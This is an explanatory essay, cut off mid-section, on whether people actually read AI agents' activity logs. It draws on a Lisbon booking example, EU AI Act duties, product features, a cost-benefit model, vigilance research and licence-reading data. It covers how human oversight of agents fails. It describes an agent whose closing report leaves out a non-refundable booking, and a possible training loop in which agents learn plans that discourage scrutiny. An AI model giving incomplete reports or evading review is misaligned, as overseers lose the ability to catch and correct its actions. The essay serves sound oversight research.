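# Do people read the activity logs and audit trails of AI agents?

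## What an agent's activity log contains and who is expected to read it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a payment account. It can book a hotel rather than just suggest one, as a chatbot would. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Consumers can now use agents. Meta's Muse can order groceries online or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, keep working on a user's projects between conversations.

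The software normally keeps a record of what happened, since the principal is usually doing something else while the agent works. Developers, lawmakers and researchers count that record as a form of oversight because someone can read it to find and correct the agent's errors.

### One errand and its records

An agent can leave four kinds of record. It may first write a plan. While it works, the surrounding software records each action and its time in an activity log, and the screen shows the user a trace of the agent's steps, often mixed with its reasoning and screenshots. At the end, the agent writes a closing report telling the user what it did.

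The log differs from the plan and the closing report mainly in who writes it. The agent writes the plan and the closing report, and closing reports tend to contain little. Separate software records each action in the log as it happens, so the log can include things the agent left out of its report. The log is an audit trail if the operator also keeps it complete and protects it from change so that it can serve as evidence later.

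An invented example shows how these records differ. A traveller asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon: flights from Manchester on Friday 12 March, back on Sunday 14 March, a hotel with free cancellation, everything under £500. The agent answers with a plan that repeats all of these conditions correctly. The software then writes this log:

| Time | Tool | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Calendar | Read 12–14 March | No conflicts |
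| 09:02:40 | Browser | Search return flights, Manchester–Lisbon | 23 results |
| 09:04:05 | Browser | Select 07:10 out, 18:35 back | £214 |
| 09:05:52 | Payment | Pay airline £214 (user approved 09:05:47) | Confirmed |
| 09:06:30 | Browser | Search hotels, 2 nights, filter "free cancellation" | 11 results |
| 09:08:14 | Browser | Open first hotel, flexible rate £189 | Rate sold out |
| 09:08:31 | Browser | Select Saver rate, same hotel | £171 |
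| 09:09:20 | Payment | Pay hotel £171 (user approved 09:09:12) | Confirmed |
| 09:09:48 | Email | Forward both confirmations to user | Sent |

In its closing report, the agent correctly tells the traveller that the flights and two nights in a hotel are booked for £385, well within budget, and that the confirmations are in the inbox. The mistake happened at 09:08:31, when the flexible rate had sold out and the agent chose the Saver rate, which the hotel does not refund. No step failed and no amount looks odd. The traveller approved the payment because the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before it runs, showed the hotel and the price but not the terms. To find the error in the log, a reader has to know what a Saver rate is and compare that line with the original request, which the log does not include.

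A fuller record would make this easier. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw and similar agents, which can run code and change files and settings on a user's computer. They concluded that a user should be able to reconstruct five things: the order of events, the files and other resources the agent touched, the permissions it had, what prompted each action, and what remains changed after the task. The Lisbon log shows the order of events clearly and records two approvals. But it gives no reason for the switch of rate and doesn't list what is left behind, in this case a non-refundable booking and perhaps a card number stored on the hotel's website. One interviewee asked for such a list, "a summary of what is still there now".

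The interviewees were often unsure whether they could tell what an agent had changed, and they wanted to check its work afterwards as well as be warned beforehand. This is good evidence that people need a way to review an agent's work, but much weaker evidence that they would do so habitually, because people responding to a mock-up in an interview are already paying attention to it.

### What the log is for

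Logs have uses besides oversight by the user. A developer who hears complaints about unwanted Saver bookings can debug the agent by searching thousands of logs for the point at which it changes rates. If the traveller and the agent's maker disagree about who should bear the £171, the log becomes evidence. And a company that has to prove to an auditor or regulator that it records its agents' actions can produce the log.

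None of these other uses requires the traveller to open the log. Debugging and disputes do need a reader, but that person comes to the log after something has gone wrong and knows roughly what to look for. Proof of compliance may require only that the log exists. A company therefore has good reasons to keep thorough logs even if no user reads them, so keeping them is very little evidence of oversight.

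Oversight requires someone to open the log, read it, notice the error, understand it and act while acting still helps. If the Lisbon hotel lets guests change their rate until midnight on the day of booking, the traveller has just under fifteen hours to do all of this. A traveller who opens the log the following week may still lose the money, however carefully they read it.

Each step depends on the one before it, so failures compound. In a made-up example where each of the five steps succeeds in four cases out of five, given that the previous one succeeded, all five succeed in only about one case in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A good result at one step is therefore weak evidence that the whole process works. Most studies measure a single step. Counts of visits and clicks help show whether people open a record, and experiments in which researchers plant errors help show whether readers notice them.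 Inquiries into breaches and frauds often focus on the last step, because the warning was already in the record and nobody acted on it.

### Who is supposed to read it

Researchers who recommend logs often don't specify who should read them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a co-written 2024 conference paper, Chan proposed three measures for deployers, the companies that run agents. Identifiers would let a third party such as a bank know that it is dealing with an agent. Real-time monitoring would catch actions that plainly break a rule, or hold a payment above a certain sum until the user has looked at it. Activity logs would cover what monitoring misses, because some harm becomes recognisable only long after the event. Chan argues that "users or deployers" who review the logs may notice that an agent took a consequential step without approval.

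That "or" leaves open which of them will read the log. The deployer can usually see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, but privacy is a reason for its staff not to read through a customer's errands. The traveller has no such obstacle and knows best what the errand was meant to achieve, but hired an agent to avoid the work. Each can reasonably assume that the other is watching. Chan acknowledges that information alone does not reduce risk, that agents will produce a great deal of it, and that people need a workable process for acting on it without harmful delay. Chan describes what logs would make possible but offers no data on whether anyone reviews them.

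In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues (2023) argued that users can notice problems and step in more easily, during a task or after it, when they know more about an agent's actions and reasoning. They also expected that users would not always have time to read activity logs at the speed or scale required, and suggested that a second AI system do the monitoring.

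*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including the terms for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The providers consistently give users rights in the output and leave them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms state that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Anthropic's terms also cover "Actions", defined to include operating other software, and state that customers use these at their own risk. They cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater.

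Treude objects that such contracts treat whatever an agent does as use by the customer, however little the customer directed it. Providers also seldom repeat these obligations in the product, so a user may see them only once, when opening the account. Moreover, a duty to evaluate output is different from a duty to read a log. The traveller's output is a pair of genuine confirmations. Reading the hotel's email carefully might reveal the missing refund, but nothing in the contract suggests checking a line about a change of rate.

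European law comes closest to naming a reader. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Four of its articles matter here:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor its operation.
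- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. Those in charge must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it.
- Article 19 obliges the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 obliges the deployer, which in the Act means the organisation using the system, to keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period. The deployer must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

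The Act only implies that someone will read the logs. It requires employers to have logs suitable for monitoring and a competent person to do the monitoring, but it does not state that this person must open the logs, or how often. An employer could satisfy the storage rules by keeping six months of unopened logs. Whether it had also met its duty to monitor would depend largely on the instructions that came with the system.

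These duties also don't help the traveller. A person who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, and booking a hotel is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even an employer whose agent screens job applicants does not have these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days beforehand, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

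### What current agents show their users

For now, what a private user can check depends on what the maker chooses to display. In the help page *Getting started with your dot*, OpenAI tells users of its Dots agents that they choose what the dot can do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a dot as having its own cloud computer and bringing results back "for your review". In these descriptions, the user reviews the finished deck or the draft email, and can do so without learning how the agent produced it.

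Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported on 2 December that the ChatGPT app was getting a new activity view, which shows a dot's background work and lets users monitor, stop or redirect it. Users can therefore correct the work in the same place they read the record of it. The view is most useful while the task is still running, which can be a short time, since the Lisbon errand took under eight minutes. OpenAI offers something similar in GPT-6 Pro, a model that can split a task among several agents. Users can follow the agents' progress and open completed tasks to see what each agent did.

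Other features make it easier to avoid reading the record. Since late October, OpenAI has let some American subscribers text with their dot, which also sends updates unprompted. Someone who texts with an agent sees only its messages unless they open the app. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act" among the company's safeguards, so OpenAI does not rely on the user's vigilance alone.

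Both OpenAI and Meta also ask for approval at important moments. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. With Meta's Muse, a user can ask for a gift, close the app and leave the agent to compare options. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Approval is a real safeguard against unwanted purchases, although the traveller in Lisbon approved both payments. It does less to catch a mistake in the comparison, because the agent compares options while the app is closed and the user sees only the resulting product and price.

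The names of these features can mislead. Microsoft lets users of its consumer assistant, Copilot, export an "activity history" as a spreadsheet file. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* explains that this history is a record of the conversation, containing what the user typed and what Copilot replied. For an agent, it would contain the request and the closing report but not the nine lines in between. OpenAI's "security history", introduced in September, does log events with their times, locations and devices, but those events are sign-ins and changes to security settings, not an agent's actions.

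Workplace agents come with more detailed records, mostly for people other than the user. OpenAI lets administrators view the activity and usage of a company's shared agents in a central console, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026). Microsoft gives the fullest account of such a record in its documentation for agents in Teams, its workplace chat program. The activity tab divides an agent's work into sessions, each running from a trigger, such as an incoming email, to the last action. It shows whether each session is running, completed or failed, and can also show the trigger, the actions, a start time, a link to where the work took place, an AI-written summary and, optionally, an explanation of the agent's reasoning.

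The Lisbon booking would appear there as completed, so a manager scanning the list for failures would pass over it. The short AI-written summary of the session's intent or activity might well omit the rate. The record may also have gaps. Microsoft advises readers who cannot find an action to ask the agent's developer whether the software is logging it correctly, but this helps only readers who already know that the action took place.

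Microsoft is clear that the main reader is the "agent manager", a person the organisation assigns to oversee the agent, and that administrators can monitor all agents through a separate security product. It is less clear about who else can see an agent's activity. On the same page, it says that people who interact with an agent can see the activity from their own sessions and, a few paragraphs later, that non-managers cannot see the agent's activity. If the second statement is correct, an employee whose email triggered the agent cannot view a log of what it did.

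## Why a reasonable person may leave a log unread

Leaving a log unread can be sensible even when the log is complete and the user can open it. Reading takes time, most logs contain no harmful error, and a reader may miss the error in one that does. A simple calculation shows when leaving a log unread is sensible.

### When reading pays

Reading a log is worth the time when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the log contains a harmful error, d is the detection rate (the chance that the reader notices it), L is the loss the reader avoids by catching it in time, and c is the effort of reading. The left side is the average gain from reading one log. The reader spends c every time, but avoids the loss only if there is an error and the reader notices it.

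Suppose an agent takes 59 actions and the user spends five seconds on each. Reading the log takes about five minutes, which costs $2.46 if the user's time is worth $30 an hour. If one log in a hundred holds a harmful error and the user would notice 30% of such errors, reading pays only when L exceeds about $820. If the user would notice 65%, the threshold falls to about $380. These inputs are illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on how often the agent goes wrong:

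| Chance of a harmful error (p) | Break-even loss if d = 30% | Break-even loss if d = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $82 | $38 |
| 1% | $820 | $380 |
| 0.1% | $8,200 | $3,800 |

Reading twenty such logs a day would take 98 minutes. If 1% of the logs contain a harmful error (p) and the reader notices 30% of those errors (d), the reader would catch one about every 17 days and miss two or three others in that time.

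The Lisbon log is much shorter. Its nine lines take 45 seconds to read, which costs 25p at £20 an hour. With the same p and d, and the whole £171 at stake, reading is worth 51p on average, more than it costs. But the traveller loses the £171 only if the trip falls through. If that happens to one trip in ten, the average loss is £17, reading is worth 5p, and the traveller is better off skipping the log. The log does contain a mistake, but the traveller must decide whether to read it before knowing that.

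For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking carefully. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were in a hurry or had seen a run of good results. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. The researchers interpret this largely as people weighing the time and effort of checking against its benefits, and less as blind trust.

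However, a run of good results is weak evidence about rare errors. An agent that makes a harmful error in one task in a hundred has about a 60% chance of completing fifty in a row without a harmful error. A user who has stopped checking will also count some errors as successes.

The rule also helps identify which logs are worth reading. If a failed payment or an odd total raises the chance of an error to 10%, the threshold in the example drops from $820 to $82. Small errors can also justify reading a log if they repeat. An agent that overpays by $20 on a weekly grocery order costs its user $1,040 over a year, so the log of the first order can be worth reading even though a single $20 overpayment wouldn't justify it.

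### Errors that cannot be undone

L is the loss that reading avoids, which can be much smaller than the damage. Suppose an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account. If the user reads the log that evening and the bank can still recover 80%, L is $4,000 and reading is easily worth five minutes. If the user reads it a week later, when the bank can recover only 10%, L is $500, which is below the $820 threshold. If the bank can recover nothing, L is zero for that payment, though the log may still help the user claim compensation or prevent a repeat.

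Reviewing a log afterwards protects users least against the actions they have most reason to fear, such as deleting the only copy of a file or emailing a confidential document to a stranger, because these are hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are difficult to reverse. But the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time and talked mostly about reviewing the output afterwards.

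The same arithmetic favours reading a permission prompt for a $5,000 payment. Ten seconds of reading costs about eight cents at $30 an hour, and L is the full $5,000 because the money has not yet left the account. At a detection rate of 30%, the prompt is worth reading even if only one such payment in 18,000 is wrong. For a $5 payment, more than one in 18 would have to be wrong. If an agent asks about every small purchase, the user therefore has little reason to read those prompts.

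### The cost of reading everything

Privacy policies raised the same problem two decades earlier. American regulators hoped that people would read them and choose websites that protected their data. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) calculated the cost if every American internet user read, once a year, the policy of each site they visited.

They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median of 2,514, which takes ten minutes at a typical reading speed. From audience data they estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those policies would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion gives 201 hours, but 244 is the figure that follows from their inputs.)

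To put a price on this time, they valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, since employers also pay overheads. They valued an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage, in line with research on how people value leisure. The total came to $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country. By comparison, all online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion in 2007.

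The estimate assumes a very diligent reader. McDonald and Cranor also timed people who skimmed a policy to answer one basic question, which took 6.3 minutes per policy, or 154 hours a year. They accept that someone who worries only about credit card theft could ignore sites that collect no card numbers. The number of sites is also uncertain, because they had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures.

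Logs could take even longer. The user with twenty logs a day needs 98 minutes to read them, about two and a half times as long as McDonald and Cranor's reader. A policy can stay the same for months, while every errand produces a new log. Users can save time by reading only the payments, but they would miss mistakes like the one in Lisbon, which was in a browser line.

The $820 threshold depends heavily on the value of the reader's time. It falls to about $120 at McDonald and Cranor's rate for leisure, $4.48 an hour, and rises to about $980 at their rate for work, $35.86 an hour.

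### Whether a few careful readers can protect everyone

Perhaps most users can leave their logs unread because a few others read theirs. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) made a similar, well-known argument about contracts in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, where they argued that customers who compare offers can protect those who do not. A firm that sells to a mass market usually cannot afford to identify careful customers or write separate contracts for them. If enough customers are careful, the firm has to offer everyone the terms those customers want.

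Schwartz and Wilde use electric clothes dryers to show how many customers must compare shops to keep prices competitive. Suppose a shop has variable costs of $200 per dryer and needs another $200 per dryer, at normal sales, to cover fixed costs and a return on investment. The competitive price is then $400. If buyers would pay up to $500 and the shop charged that, it would earn $300 above variable cost on each sale instead of $200, so it would need two thirds of its normal sales to break even. But it would lose every customer who also visited a cheaper shop. Once more than a third of customers compare at least two shops, overcharging loses money. Schwartz and Wilde cite a survey in which 35% of people buying major appliances had visited two or more shops.

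They were less confident about contract terms. Comparing terms takes more effort than comparing prices, so a firm can compete hard on price while hiding an unfavorable clause in the small print. The argument also requires a substantial minority to read the terms, but research that McDonald and Cranor cite found that people seldom read privacy policies.

A more basic difficulty with logs is that each one describes a single person's errand, while a standard contract is the same for every customer. If careful readers force a firm to drop a bad clause from the contract, everyone benefits. Another customer who spots a Saver rate in their own log can correct their own booking but does not help the traveller in Lisbon.

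Two of Schwartz and Wilde's other conditions are also doubtful for agent logs. The first is that shoppers compare offers before buying. A log exists only after the agent has acted, so it can influence only the user's next choice of agent. The second is that firms cannot easily tell careful customers from careless ones. A company that hosts its agent's logs could record who opens them and give those users better service or quicker refunds without improving the agent for anyone else.

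A user can more reasonably rely on other people to read the logs when an agent makes the same error for many users. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable room whenever the flexible rate has sold out, and does this on 10,000 errands. If users read the log for one errand in a thousand and notice 30% of the errors in the logs they read, about three people will find the fault. Their complaints could be enough to get it corrected for everyone, if the developer takes complaints seriously. Other people's reading doesn't protect a user from a one-off mistake, such as an agent misreading that user's email.

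Users also cannot rely on satisfied customers to tell them which agents are careful. Schwartz and Wilde note that models of this kind leave out "credence" qualities, such as whether a car needed a repair, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. A traveller who takes the trip as planned never discovers that the agent booked a non-refundable hotel room, and may recommend the agent to friends.

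### Why readers miss rare errors

So far d has been fixed, but it tends to fall when people watch for a long time or when errors are rare. Bainbridge (1983) used Mackworth's experiments to argue in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reading twenty logs in one sitting would take more than three times as long. The comparison is loose, because someone reading a log can take a break without missing anything, but it is a reason to doubt that the twentieth log gets as much attention as the first.

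Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images somewhat like those on a baggage scanner. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found nearly the same pattern when people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 10% of tools when half of the images contained one, 19% when 1 in 10 did, and 31% when 1 in 50 did.

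Fleck and Mitroff then gave a second group a key for reversing their previous answer, and this group missed only 10% of the rarest targets. Many people had apparently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit, a fraction of a second too soon. This is encouraging for log readers, who can scroll back. But participants spent less than three seconds on each image on average, and a log reader who does not know what a Saver rate is will not correct the mistake by looking again.

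Later research suggests that the problem is harder to fix than Fleck and Mitroff hoped. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Several remedies have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Very rare targets can be especially hard to find. In a mobile game about airport security, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

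These are all visual searches, and most of them have a target that the searcher can recognise at once. Log readers have to understand text and often do not know what form the error will take, so the percentages do not carry over directly. If the direction of the effect does, making an agent more reliable reduces the value of reading its logs in two ways, because there are fewer errors to find and readers miss a larger share of them. In Fleck and Mitroff's first group, cutting the frequency of targets from 10% to 2% also cut the detection rate from 81% to 69%, so p × d fell nearly sixfold while p fell fivefold.

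Studies of agents also find low detection rates. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when an agent's steps appeared in a long display with summaries in between. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people who knew some Python used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

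Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at four or five out of five. People with such misplaced confidence will overestimate what their checking achieves, and may be less willing to spend the extra time that better checking seems to require. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference was probably time spent on the repair, but it suggests that a reader who wants a higher d must usually accept a higher c.

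Another third of the tasks contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and this seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect. Someone who reads logs from a reliable agent gets far fewer reminders that it can fail, so they may notice fewer than 39% of errors.

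### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

Bainbridge's study of automated factories and aircraft gives reasons to expect that people will get worse at checking an agent's work with practice. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the process themselves lose the skill to do so, and taking over when something unusual has gone wrong demands more skill than normal operation.

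Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them write a log by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that it worked, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

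Much of this concerns physical control under time pressure, which an ordinary user of an agent seldom faces, but the loss of knowledge is more relevant. A traveller who books hotels every month knows that the cheapest rate is often non-refundable. After two years of leaving bookings to an agent, they may read "Saver rate" in a log and not realise that the booking could be non-refundable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at the thinking they need to judge the result, and new users may never learn it. Repeated requests for approval tire users. As people follow the work less closely, they find it harder to step in when needed.

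Mitchell and colleagues add that training could lead users to check agents' plans even less. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a system has done well, but a tired user may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. If developers train the next version on such approvals, it may learn to write plans that discourage scrutiny. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

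The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports one part of the argument, that detection depends on skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If agents erode people's programming skills, detection should suffer, and one of the earlier interviewees already described their coding as "getting rusty". But if using agents had already damaged people's ability to check, participants with more experience of AI agents should have done worse than the others, and they did not. With only 36 participants, all tested at one point in time, the study could easily have missed a gradual decline.

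Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, the first being that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite programmers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes a decline plausible, but it does not measure how fast people who supervise agents lose the ability.

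Better tools, including richer audit logs, can solve only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that let people review related actions together and that require a check before consequential steps. But a richer log still depends on a reader with the energy and knowledge to use it, and no interface can give a tired employee a break or match a reviewer to the right task. They therefore also ask employers to limit long sessions, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

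They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a system's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants about each planted target right after it appeared. The participants then found more of the real targets, although the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled them. A company could use this method with paid reviewers, but a private user would have to spend time finding fake errors as well as real ones, which raises c.

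The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on users' preferences cannot replace it when users prefer answers that sound confident. A weaker version of the objection is consistent with the break-even rule, since reading can stop being worthwhile long before an agent becomes perfect. Whether it does depends on how much people entrust to more reliable agents. If the chance of a harmful error falls from 1% to 0.1% and users respond by trusting agents with ten times as much money, reading a log is worth as much as before, provided that readers still notice the same share of errors.

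## Usage and payment data on policies, company filings and statements

If reading a record often takes more effort than it is worth, most people would leave most records unread. Data from web servers, browsers and payment networks can help check this because they show what people open and pay for, whereas people may overstate their reading in surveys. The richest data of this kind concern software licences, company accounts and card payments.

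### Who opens a software licence

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

The method comes from an earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), which covered 45,091 households and 66 companies. A research company had recruited American households that agreed to install software recording every web page they visited and how long they stayed. Bakos and colleagues took the records for January 2007, found the web address of every licence on the companies' sites, and counted the visits that included one of those addresses. They excluded companies that made buyers accept the licence at checkout, so that opening it was always a choice.

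Many visitors to a software company's website are not shopping. They may want a manual or a fix for a program they already own, and counting them would understate the share of shoppers who read the licence. Bakos and colleagues therefore tried several definitions of a shopper. Among visits of at least two pages to companies that sell software, 55 of 120,545 (0.05%) included the licence. Among visits of at least five pages, the share was 0.07%. Among people who had started to pay, with each person's visits over the month combined, it was 6 of 3,534 (0.17%).

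People who open a licence also tend to read little of it. Bakos and colleagues counted any visit of a second or more. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes eight to ten minutes to read. The median visit lasted 29 seconds, long enough for a typical adult to read about 120 to 145 words, or roughly 6% of the average licence.

The browsing records could miss people who printed the licence to read later or learned about its terms elsewhere. Bakos and colleagues checked the second possibility by looking at visits to 25 consumer and technology websites that might discuss licences. In 148,552 sessions, three people reached a page with such information.

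These rates do not carry over directly to agent logs, because a licence describes what might happen, while a log lists what an agent has already done, often with the reader's own money. Who opened the licences, and for which products, may be a better guide. Visitors opened them more often for free programs, where they may have suspected a catch, and less often for companies with high revenues. Older and richer visitors also opened them more often. This roughly fits the break-even rule, since people looked more when they had a reason to expect trouble or could read more easily.

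If users of agents behave the same way, they will check an unknown developer's agent more often than one from OpenAI or Meta, regardless of which makes more mistakes. But the pattern is based on fewer than a hundred licence openings, and one result doesn't fit it. After the analysis controlled for revenue, visitors opened the licences of publicly listed companies slightly more often than those of unlisted ones.

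### Whether a more prominent link helps

A designer might respond by putting the record where users cannot miss it. In 2009 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model rules, applied this idea to licences. It recommended that online sellers show buyers the licence and make them click "I agree" before paying. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* used the same browsing records to test whether this would lead more people to read the licence.

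Marotta-Wurgler compared 22 sellers that put a link to the licence beside an "I agree" box with 56 that only posted it somewhere on their site. Buyers from the first group had to accept the licence but could do so without opening it.

| Visits counted | Opened the licence, posted on site | Opened the licence, link beside "I agree" |
|---|---|---|
| At least two pages | 40 of 120,545 (0.03%) | 8 of 11,184 (0.07%) |
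| At least five pages | 37 of 67,769 (0.05%) | 7 of 4,513 (0.16%) |
| Reached checkout | 4 of 4,485 (0.09%) | 2 of 381 (0.52%) |
| Reached checkout, month's visits combined | 4 of 2,786 (0.14%) | 3 of 205 (1.46%) |

(Marotta-Wurgler counts 40 openings in the 120,545 visits where the 2009 paper counts 55. Both are far below one in 1,000.)

Across six ways of counting, the "I agree" link raised the share of readers by an average of 0.36 percentage points, or about one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. The apparent tenfold rise in the bottom row rests on three of 205 buyers, and the other 202 agreed to a contract they had not opened. Marotta-Wurgler puts the plausible range for that 1.46% at 0% to 3%. After adjustment for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the effect at checkout was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and in the broader groups it was slightly negative.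 The sellers chose their own designs, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Three other sellers displayed the full licence text in a box on the payment page. Every buyer there counted as having opened the licence, so only the time spent on the page is informative. The median was 65 seconds, during which buyers also had to enter details such as their name, address and card number. Similarly, clicking "approve" on an AI agent's permission prompt is very weak evidence that the user read it, because the agent can't continue without the click.

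Reading the terms may not have affected purchases much either. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that shoppers who opened a licence were about as likely to buy when it strongly favoured the seller as when it did not. The click data cannot show whether these shoppers misunderstood the terms or understood them and cared more about the price.

Marotta-Wurgler also accepts that ignoring a licence can be sensible. Harsh clauses seldom apply, so a buyer may do best to read the contract only after something has gone wrong. Users can treat some agent logs the same way. If groceries don't arrive, the user can open the log that evening and find out why. This works only for errors that the user will notice in time, unlike the Saver rate in Lisbon.

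### How many people download an annual report

Investors have stronger reasons to read than people buying a photo editor do. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file an annual report with the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it on a free website called EDGAR. For every request, the site's server logs the time, the file and the requesting computer's internet address.

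In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests in these logs from 2003 to 2012. The average listed company's annual report received 28.4 requests immediately after filing. Citing the same paper, Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018) explains that this figure covers the day of filing and the next day, and that the median company received only nine requests on the first day. Extending the count to five days raised the average to just 28.9.

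Estimating the number of readers from a server log takes some guesswork, because most of the traffic comes from software. The University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log* describes how Loughran and McDonald filter their data. They remove self-identified robots, and then any address that downloads 50 or more filings in a day. For 2003 to 2015, the filters reduced more than 15 billion records to about 220 million.

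This rule can count slow robots as readers. It can also filter out a busy analyst, or an investment firm whose staff share one internet address and download 50 filings between them, so the data may omit some of the most diligent readers.

Investors can also get the same information without visiting EDGAR. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, mention companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg, whose terminals are standard in finance. A data company may download a filing once and supply it to thousands of customers. The logs are also incomplete. The SEC warns in its notes on the *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) that they do not capture all traffic and that logs from July 2017 to May 2020 are no longer available.

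The figure of 28.4 therefore counts only direct requests from one website. The number of readers could be much higher, though some evidence suggests it is not enormous. Advisor Perspectives cites a newspaper report that people downloaded General Electric's 2013 annual report only 800 times from the company's own site in a year, although many of its shareholders were private individuals. Loughran and McDonald found little difference in requests between companies with and without publicly traded shares. The difference should have been large if people had mainly been using the reports to choose shares.

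Loughran and McDonald conclude that investors generally do not research companies from the original documents. The commentary in Advisor Perspectives suggests this is because annual reports have lost most of their usefulness to investors. If so, investors lose nothing by not reading them. Download counts cannot show whether they miss anything useful, but share prices can help, because they should move when enough investors learn something important.

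### When share prices miss a change in wording

In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) looked for information in company reports that share prices did not yet reflect. They collected the annual and quarterly reports of American listed companies from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report contained 44,430 words, which would take about three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of the text tends to repeat the previous year's, so Cohen and colleagues focused on the changes.

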